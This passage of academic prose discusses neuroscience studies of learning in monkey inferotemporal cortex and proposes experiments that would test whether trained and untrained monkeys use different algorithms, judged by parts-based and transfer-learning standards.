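Another limitation is that the trained and untrained monkeys were different animals. In a statistical test, the differences were larger than individual variation would explain, but each group had only three monkeys. In *Enhanced neural plasticity in monkey TE compared to TEO during learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by recording from two monkeys as the animals learned to sort images into categories. Within IT cortex, neurons in area TEO distinguished the categories better at first, but only those in area TE improved with learning.

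Combining these methods could produce a transfer test. After object training, monkeys' IT cortex held about 50% more decodable information about an object's size, but information about its rotation did not change significantly. Experimenters could teach trained and untrained monkeys to judge size and rotation. Trained monkeys might learn both tasks faster because they are used to being taught, so the informative result would be a larger advantage for size than for rotation.

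Experimenters could compare the two standards using a task that different algorithms can solve. They could adapt the experiment on joint and separate shape detectors, teaching monkeys to sort elephants and cars into one group and dogs and chairs into another, then teaching them a new grouping. They could then stimulate neurons that respond to elephants and see whether the monkeys' choices about cars changed too. If the monkeys that learned the new grouping quickly had states that an experimenter could change one at a time, and the slow learners did not, transfer would have correctly predicted a difference in parts. If good recordings and stimulation showed the same organisation in fast and slow learners, then under the parts-based standard the monkeys would share an algorithm and differ in how they learn, but under the transfer-learning standard they would still use different algorithms.
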